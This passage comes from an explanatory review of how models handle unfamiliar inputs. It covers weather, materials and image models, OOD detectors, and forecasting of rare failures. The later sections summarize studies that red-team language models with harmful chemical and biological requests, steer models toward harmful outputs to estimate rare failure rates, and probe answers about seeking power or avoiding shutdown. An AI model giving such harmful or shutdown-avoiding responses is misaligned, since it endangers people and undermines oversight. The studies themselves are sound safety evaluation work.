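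The model's errors on hydrogen compounds also became biased as training data increased. They were centered around zero when the model had trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials, but with more data it consistently overestimated formation energy. It had learned the chemistry of other elements more precisely, and that chemistry applied poorly to hydrogen. Its predictions could still be useful for ranking candidate materials, since their correlation with the correct values was about 0.7 in one of the smaller databases. A simple linear correction can remove much of this kind of bias, but fitting one requires some measurements of hydrogen compounds.

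Model selection may account for part of the increase. Li, Rubungo and colleagues chose each model's settings once, using ID validation data, because tuning them for more than 700 tests would have taken too long. They also found that longer training could raise OOD error. In the fluorine test, XGBoost's OOD error fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its ID error kept falling. Validation data with a few fluorine compounds might have led them to stop near round 20. They did not test this, and it would have made fluorine slightly less new to the model.

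### A weather model without strong cyclones

Weather forecasting allows a more direct test, because researchers can remove the most extreme events from the training data and see whether a model predicts them from milder ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in steps of a few hours. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the available record doesn't include it.

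They trained FourCastNet on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, for the years 1979 to 2015. From one version of the training set, they removed every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, along with a quarter of the samples. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

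The models trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast Category 5 strength. Pressure in their forecasts barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas a Category 5 cyclone in ERA5 falls below 970. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in the training set, the models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, they forecast only a Category 3 storm, with no indication that the forecast was wrong. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions reached the Category 5 threshold, though about a day late, so the smaller number of samples can't explain the failure.

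All versions had similar accuracy on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks. A forecaster who relied on these ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer the models that could forecast the strongest storms.

### What storms elsewhere contributed

The reduced training set still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa. These did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Heat from condensing water powers a tropical cyclone, while storms at higher latitudes draw energy from contrasts between warm and cold air. Low pressure in these training examples therefore occurred with different patterns of wind and temperature than in a tropical cyclone.

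Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean helped the model forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and one without those from the North Atlantic. In the ocean whose strong cyclones were left out of its training data, each version did much better than the models trained on no strong cyclones at all, and many of its forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. The version without strong western Pacific cyclones performed about as well as the model with the full training set on 3 of the 13 storms there, but it did worse overall, perhaps because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from.

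A follow-up in *Science Advances*, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, October 2026), distinguishes translocation, which is learning from similar events elsewhere, from extrapolation, which is learning from weaker events. It examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In the area around the city, rainfall reached 60 millimeters in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training data of three newer weather models. Two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. The third, FuXi, predicted the storm but less than 33 millimeters of rain.

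The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so this looks like extrapolation only if one considers the Dubai area alone. Sun and colleagues therefore call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan, and an event stronger than any similar one in the worldwide training data a global gray swan. They found signs of translocation and none of extrapolation, but they did not retrain the models from scratch without the other storms, as was done in the cyclone experiment. The Dubai storm was probably an unseen case, in the terminology used for the camera traps. Sun and colleagues estimate that a day this wet occurs there about once in 150 years, which gives it roughly a 75% chance of being absent from a 42-year record.

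### Newer forecasts of extreme storms

Newer models forecast real cyclones more accurately, but this does not settle whether they can extrapolate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three models that produce many possible forecasts for each storm. For about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025, one of them, FGN, gave the observed locations a higher probability than the leading physics-based system did. It still tended to underestimate peak winds. A cyclone's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones had predicted tracks well. The 2026 study removed no storms from the training data, so it does not overturn the 2025 finding.

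Their comparison also shows how an older, larger dataset can keep influencing a model. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN's developers trained it on ERA5 and then on more detailed weather analyses, but the range of wind strengths in its forecasts stayed close to ERA5's. More years of ERA5 would not correct that bias. The Dubai study also attributes poor forecasts of extremes partly to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more readily than small, sharp ones. It treats this as an error in the training process separate from the shortage of extreme examples, so the two problems may need different remedies.

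*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes extrapolation beyond the training record as an open question, and warns that randomly splitting storms into training and test sets can't answer it. A random split puts similarly extreme storms in both sets, so researchers have to withhold the strongest storms from training to test extrapolation.

### Small gains against altered pictures

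In image classification, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters inputs to cause errors. The team altered pictures in six ways, including color changes, geometric masks and the distortions from ImageNet-C. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of pictures that a model classified correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it.

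Averaged over the six kinds of alteration, the trend for a training set of x images was

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(x)

Every tenfold increase in data therefore lowered the rate by about 3.2 percentage points. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, about 18,000 times as many, would lower it from 36% to 23%.

Even this modest gain may not come mainly from the data. Models with more training data also tended to have more parameters, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula that included both:

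attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

For a model of fixed size, the same 18,000-fold increase in data would lower the attack success rate by only about 2 points. The formula can't precisely separate the effect of data from that of model size, because the 36 models also differed in design and training method. The most robust model, the largest DINOv2, had an attack success rate of 10.3% and was trained on a curated set of 142 million images. SigLIP models came close to that rate with about 155 times as much data.

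These tests are milder than the word "adversarial" may suggest. The alterations were not optimized against a particular model, and some models had probably been trained on similar pictures from the web, as with the ImageNet-C distortions discussed earlier. An attacker who can inspect a model's parameters can search for the changes most likely to fool it. Zimmerli and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, so the logarithmic trend may not apply to it.

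### Finding and using relevant data

A small dataset can work well if it covers the relationships that a new input depends on. Li, Rubungo and colleagues built a dataset of about 1,200 materials from only six neighboring metals, chromium to copper. When they left out one metal at a time, XGBoost's R² was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random test. In the hydrogen test, a training set of a million materials without hydrogen gave much worse results than one of 10,000.

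Variety in the training data helps if it includes the features that will change in new inputs. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained three image classifiers on pictures, half of which had geometric masks over them. The classifiers learned to cope with masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with new color schemes. More masks in the same colors probably would not have fixed that weakness. The cyclone experiment followed the same pattern, since the physics of the storms differed little between oceans but more between tropical and extratropical storms.

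Developers can also add data about rare events. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on general atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database. The paper reports that the model forecasts intensity better than specialized regional models do, despite its much coarser grid. This suggests that a shortage of relevant examples had limited earlier models at least as much as a lack of fine detail had, although WeatherNext Cyclones also differed from them in other ways.

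When relevant examples are scarce, a developer has to decide whether to train on them or use them to choose a model. Rubachev and colleagues compared the two uses after making the shift between training and test data more severe in three of their tabular datasets. In the flight-delay dataset, for example, they restricted the training data to the pandemic months of March to December 2020 and tested on flights from 2024. They had between 5,000 and 40,000 validation examples from conditions closer to those in the test data.

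They added these examples to the context of TabPFN v3.5, another tabular foundation model, and its OOD performance improved, especially when the training set was small. But as they added more of the less relevant training data, its performance began to decline in all three tasks. One possible reason is that the added data diluted the relevant examples. Forty thousand relevant examples make up 80% of a context with 10,000 other examples, but only 6% of one with 640,000.

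An MLP that used the same examples only for model selection was generally more stable and sometimes improved as the training set grew. It gained little from 40,000 validation examples instead of 5,000, so most of those examples might have been more useful for training. Rubachev and colleagues suggest choosing an MLP's settings, then retraining it with the validation examples included, but they leave open how best to divide the examples between training and model selection.

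## How systems detect an unfamiliar input

The weather models that had never trained on strong cyclones underestimated Hurricane Lee without any sign of trouble. Developers use out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors to provide such a sign. A detector combines a score S(x), which should be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, with a threshold λ:

accept x if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise raise an alarm

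Most of the detectors discussed here are post-hoc, meaning a developer adds them to a trained classifier without retraining it. The developer usually has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance, so they must choose the detector's threshold using in-distribution (ID) data.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

A classifier computes one number for each of its labels, called a logit. The softmax formula converts the logits f_1, f_2 and so on into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities:

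S(x) = max_k e^(f_k) / Σ_c e^(f_c)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the highest softmax probability as a baseline score, but warned that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own, partly because softmax only compares labels with one another. A strange object may fit every label badly but still get a high probability for "deer" because it fits the other labels much worse. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the first label a probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4.

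The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k)

Lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. The two sets of logits above have energies of about −10 and −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example. A classifier's highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for one from an unfamiliar collection, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a much clearer difference.

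Energy can also be misleading because a classifier may give some labels larger logits than others regardless of the image. If "deer" is such a label, a strange object that resembles a deer may be scored as more familiar than a real badger. *TriScore* (2026) reduces this bias by subtracting each label's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

Some developers also train the classifier to give high energy to stand-in OOD examples. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the best possible result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the ID data from the stand-ins. Such a classifier may fail on unfamiliar inputs that resemble neither.

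### Scores from distances

Other detectors use the classifier's features, the list of numbers that the network computes before the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features z lie from the average features μ_c of the closest label c:

S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is a matrix that describes how features usually vary around their label's average. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that usually vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the squared distance for the first feature and 16 for the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes this score at several layers of the network and combines the results.

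The method treats each label's features as a single bell-shaped cloud, with the same spread for every label. If pictures of deer by day and by night form two separate clouds, their average may lie in the empty space between them, and a strange input that lands there will get an excellent score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to actual training examples:

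S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th closest training example, after scaling every list of features to length 1. To set the threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for each example in a reference dataset and sorts the results. With 200,000 photographs and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 190,000th smallest distance.

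The nearest-neighbor score can make rare cases look unfamiliar. The reserve's training set has only two weasel pictures, so if k is 50, the fiftieth-closest example to a new weasel picture is always something else. Lowering k would make new weasel pictures look more familiar, but a few corrupted frames in the training set could then do the same for other corrupted frames. Both distance scores also fail when the network's features omit whatever is new about an input. If training has made the features insensitive to lighting, an infrared picture of a deer may have almost the same features as one taken with a flash.

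### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks grow more confident as inputs move away from the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a ReLU network almost always becomes highly confident far from its training data. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number t, the input eventually stays in one region, where each logit has the form a + bt. The label with the largest b then pulls steadily ahead of the others. With logits of 2 + 2t and 1 + 3t, for example, the second label's probability is 50% at t = 1, 98.2% at t = 5 and 99.99% at t = 10.

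The energy score has the same problem whenever the largest b is positive. The squared Mahalanobis distance generally grows with t², so it would flag the input. The nearest-neighbor score may not, because scaling the features to length 1 removes that growth.

Pixel values have fixed limits, so a photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, although a faulty sensor reading might be. For images, Hein and colleagues added a training step that enforces low confidence far from the training data, and test error stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra label whose probability comes to exceed that of every other label as inputs get farther from the training data.

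### How researchers grade detectors

The most common grade is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half:

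AUROC = P(S(x_ID) > S(x_OOD)) + ½ P(S(x_ID) = S(x_OOD))

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. If three ID inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 5 and 2, the ID input scores higher in five of the six ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) measures performance at a single threshold. The tester sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, then reports the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

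AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, and neither does FPR95. An operator's experience does depend on it. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share d of them with a false alarm rate of f, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and has a 5% false alarm rate.

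| Unfamiliar inputs | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |

When 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the false alarm rate is 5%, only about 1 alarm in 530 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%. AUROC hardly reflects performance at such low rates, because that part of the curve contributes at most 0.0001 to the score.

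Collecting more training data can therefore make alarms less reliable. In the earlier power-law example, the unseen share falls from 9.4% after a thousand draws to 0.094% after a billion. If a detector flagged 95% of unseen items and 5% of all others in both cases, the share of alarms raised by unseen items would fall from 66% to 1.8%. To prevent this, the false alarm rate has to fall along with the unseen share.

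### Rare examples and wrong labels

A low score can also have different causes. Suppose the training set contains one correctly labeled picture of a swimming deer and one ordinary picture of a deer mislabeled "boar". A model may give both labels a low probability. Researchers call the uncertainty in the first case epistemic, and more pictures of swimming deer would reduce it. They call uncertainty from noise such as the wrong label aleatoric, and more pictures would not correct that label. A developer should collect more examples like the swimming deer but correct or remove the mislabeled picture.

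In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether extra information could separate atypical examples from mislabeled ones. They altered CIFAR-100 and its ten-label counterpart, CIFAR-10, so that 20% of examples were atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels. In one version, each atypical picture appeared once and each typical picture twice. In another, the atypical pictures were those that an existing score ranked as least consistent with the rest. The researchers then trained networks for 60 passes through the data and tracked the probability each network gave to a picture's assigned label.

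Without data augmentation, the probabilities for the atypical and mislabeled pictures increasingly overlapped during training, until they no longer distinguished the two groups. Adding random flips and crops separated the groups much better. The altered copies give the network more chances to learn from a valid but unusual picture, but a wrong label still conflicts with the correct labels on similar pictures. Late in training, though, the network began to memorize the wrong labels, and the groups overlapped slightly again.

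The best separation came from augmenting every picture for three passes and then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities. In the frequency-based version, this approach also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.1%, compared with 67.7% for augmenting everything, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 54.3%.

"Rare" in that version meant one copy instead of two, which is far less rare than two weasels among 200,000 pictures. Random label errors may also be easier to find than the errors of a volunteer who consistently confuses two similar species. The method sorts training examples that already have labels, so an operator can't use it to explain an alarm about a new picture.

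The word "anomaly" covers both of these cases and many others. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) divides anomalies in data into three broad groups, nine types and 63 subtypes. All of them are deviations from the rest of a dataset, not from a theory. A person 246 cm tall is anomalous because of a single extreme value. A ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall has an ordinary age and an ordinary height in an unusual combination, like an ordinary picture of a deer with the ordinary label "boar". A winter with many unusually warm days is anomalous as a group, even if no single day is. A detector that scores one picture at a time would miss a similar anomaly at the reserve, such as a week in which every camera recorded only foxes.

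### Whether more accurate classifiers detect better

Earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but many of them varied the type of network as well as its training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the type of network and the data fixed. They tested 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that different developers had trained on ImageNet in different ways, pairing each with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD test sets. These sets ranged from objects similar to the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

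Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.19% of ImageNet test images correctly, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Across all the models it was 0.04, which almost completely hid the pattern. Most of the models below that level had adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading inputs, so the rise may partly reflect that method rather than accuracy in general.

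Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compressed the classifiers' features and narrowed the range of their largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlapped more. Detectors based on outputs or on particular patterns of activity degraded most, while those based on distances or broader statistics degraded less. The combination of classifier and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either one alone. Several detectors worked best on the standard ResNet-50, perhaps because their designers had developed them on it.

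Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors merely identify pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This table shows how well three of them distinguished OOD pictures from two groups of ID pictures:

| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified ID pictures | AUROC, misclassified ID pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM (statistics from many layers) | 0.897 | 0.897 |

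Detectors that use the highest class probability often confuse a familiar picture that the classifier has misnamed with an unfamiliar one. This particularly affects rare cases, which classifiers misname more often. The experiment by Krumpl and colleagues doesn't show how detection changes with more data, because all 56 classifiers were trained on ImageNet. The researchers used ResNet-50 for the main study and ran only a preliminary check on a newer type of network.

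### A controlled test for a language model

Large language models train on such broad collections of text that researchers struggle to say what lies outside them. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on TinyStories, a dataset with a clear boundary. It consists of simple stories written by GPT-4 and should contain no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens.

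They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. For a list x of 512 internal numbers, it computes the strengths z of 4,096 features and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalizes heavy use of features, and λ here sets the balance between them. An input unlike the training text should need more features to describe it.

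Suresh and colleagues added typos to 50 stories that the model had not trained on. They varied the share of misspelled words, with at most one typo per word, and tested 50 random arrangements at each share. The number of distinct features active during a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word contained a typo, the count in the model's sixth layer was nearly 30% higher on average than for the clean text.

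This is good evidence that the model's internal activity changes with unfamiliar input, but to detect such input from an average increase in the count, an operator would also need to know how much the count varies among ordinary stories. Typos are common on the web, so the same misspelled story might not be OOD for a model trained on web data.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can detect every kind of unfamiliar input. They consider an algorithm trained only on examples from the ID source, then tested on a mixture in which a share α of inputs comes from an OOD source. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error for every permitted pair of sources and every α. If all pairs are permitted, no algorithm can achieve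 this, except in trivial cases.

One obstacle is that ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose ID inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2, and OOD inputs from 1 to 3. Let α be the fraction of inputs that are OOD. A detector that accepts everything up to 2 misses half the OOD inputs, for an error of α/2. A detector that rejects everything above 1 wrongly rejects half the ID inputs, for an error of (1 − α)/2. The better choice depends on α, which can't be learned from the training data. More training data would show more precisely where the ID range ends, but it wouldn't determine whether to accept an input of 1.5.

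Detection can be impossible even without overlap. The reserve's photographs include no forest cat, which the detector should accept, and no infrared deer, which it should reject. Nothing in them shows that their source could have produced the cat but not the deer. Fang and colleagues prove that detection cannot be learned in this situation for models of limited flexibility that can accept an unlimited number of different inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the result to models of any flexibility, even if the number of training examples needed may differ from source to source.

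Restrictions on the possible sources can make detection learnable again:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** Fang and colleagues show that a large enough network can then learn to detect OOD inputs if the sources don't overlap. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible ones that the guarantee has little practical value.
- **A finite number of possible ID sources.** For each one, a single rule must also come close to the lowest achievable error on the ID source and on every OOD source that might accompany it.
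- **Limits on density.** The probability density of the inputs must stay within fixed bounds over a finite region, and the available models must include one that makes no errors.
- **Smoothness.** Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if the sources don't overlap and the density of either the ID or the OOD source changes smoothly.
- **A minimum gap.** Every OOD input must lie more than some known distance τ from every input that the ID source can produce.

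When a minimum gap separates ID from OOD inputs, Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an OOD input. As the training set grows, it rejects fewer familiar inputs by mistake because more of them are close to a training example, though tail cases are the last to benefit. One sample size is enough to make these false alarms rare for every ID source confined to a region of limited width. For other sources, the number of examples needed depends on the source.

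A minimum gap is plausible when the OOD inputs differ in both subject and style, as textures do from handwritten digits. It is much less plausible for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures look alike. Fang and colleagues warn that such similar datasets may overlap, which may make detection unlearnable, and they leave the theory of these cases open. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because the benchmarks happen to have convenient properties, such as a gap.

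## How rare failures are forecast and found in deployment

A detector checks inputs one at a time, after a system is in use. Before release, a developer also wants to know how often the system will fail, including in ways no test has yet produced. This is hard to predict because users may give the system thousands or millions of times as many inputs as its testers did.

### What clean tests can rule out

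Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs, and failures are independent of one another. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system fails on one query in a million, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 0.1% in 1,000 tests and about 63% in a million uses. A system that handles a million queries a day would fail once a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. About 37% of days would pass without a failure, and some would have two or more.

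Testers face the reverse problem, because they know the results and want the failure rate. If all n tests pass, they can set an upper limit on the failure rate by finding the rate p at which all n would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and a system at that limit would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

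The rule counts every passed test equally, even if some came much closer to failure than others.

### Forecasting from near failures

Because a language model samples its text, it can answer the same query in different ways. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behavior. Two queries may both have produced only harmless responses so far, although one has a 1 in 100 chance of a bad response and the other 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast what will happen with many more queries:

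1. Draw m test queries from the source that will supply queries in deployment, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Higher scores mean higher probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. To forecast for n queries, find the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a.
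5. Convert that score back to a probability, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the logarithm of S(ψ) fall in a nearly straight line at high scores.

Suppose the fitted line says that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Between those two points, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

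| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries, one response each, would probably have seen no failure. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries are likely to include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among n queries the worst-query risk. They also forecast the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers every query once:

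aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any responses.

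For comparison, they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. Most queries are nearly harmless, and a curve that describes them well may describe the dangerous few badly. The table converts the average errors, which Jones and colleagues measured in powers of ten, into factors:

| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
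|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, typical error | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behavior frequency from 1,000 queries, typical error | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, typical error | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The typical error was still a factor of 50 because a few forecasts were far off. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so in many of these misses both the forecast and the true probability were tiny.

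Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety, because they may persuade a developer to release a system that isn't ready. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would be too low half the time, whereas the line's forecasts tend to be too high. In a related experiment, the overestimates grew as the team forecast further ahead.

They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no set of instructions in the test sample had made the unwanted answer the more likely one. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in a real task.

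### When users ask something else

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. Suppose 1% of a million deployment queries use a trick that is absent from the test source and works once in 100 attempts. That trick alone would cause about 100 failures, whatever the forecast was. Jones and colleagues expect past queries to be representative for many risks, and suggest drawing the test set from earlier use or a small trial release. But they acknowledge that attackers change their queries when old ones fail, and that users try new things as models improve.

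Even if the source of queries doesn't change, ten queries are few to base a forecast on, and the ten worst in a small test may not yet follow the straight line. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would have cost too much. They propose updating the forecast as real queries arrive during deployment, which would give later warnings but rely less on the original test set.

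### Measuring a rare response with fewer samples

Calculating the probability of one particular sentence takes little compute, but a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. Generating responses repeatedly and counting the harmful ones is more realistic. If 500 responses to a query are all harmless, however, the rule of three implies only that the query's chance of eliciting a harmful response is probably below 0.6%.

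Angell and colleagues found that such low probabilities are common. They gave five safety-trained language models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the safety training. An automated judge decided whether each response was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
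| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would by itself put about 63% of requests in that column. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's responses. The models are also small by current standards.

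To avoid generating 10,000 responses per query, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. If k responses x₁ to x_k come from the altered model, the estimate for the original is

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

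where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, P is the probability that the original model gives that response, and Q is the probability that the altered model gives it.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely, so it responds harmfully once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original model would probably give no harmful responses, while the altered model would give about 50. Counting each of those as 1/1,000 gives an estimate for the original model of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000.

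Real responses don't all become more likely by the same factor. If the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful response that the original gives more often, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model similar to the original, for example by letting the altered model write only the start of a response and the original finish it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling to get matching estimates. They could do this because they had full access to the models, which outside testers of a commercial system often lack.

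They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to another. To forecast harm on untested requests, Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to estimates for many requests, much as Jones and colleagues had done.

### The curse of rarity

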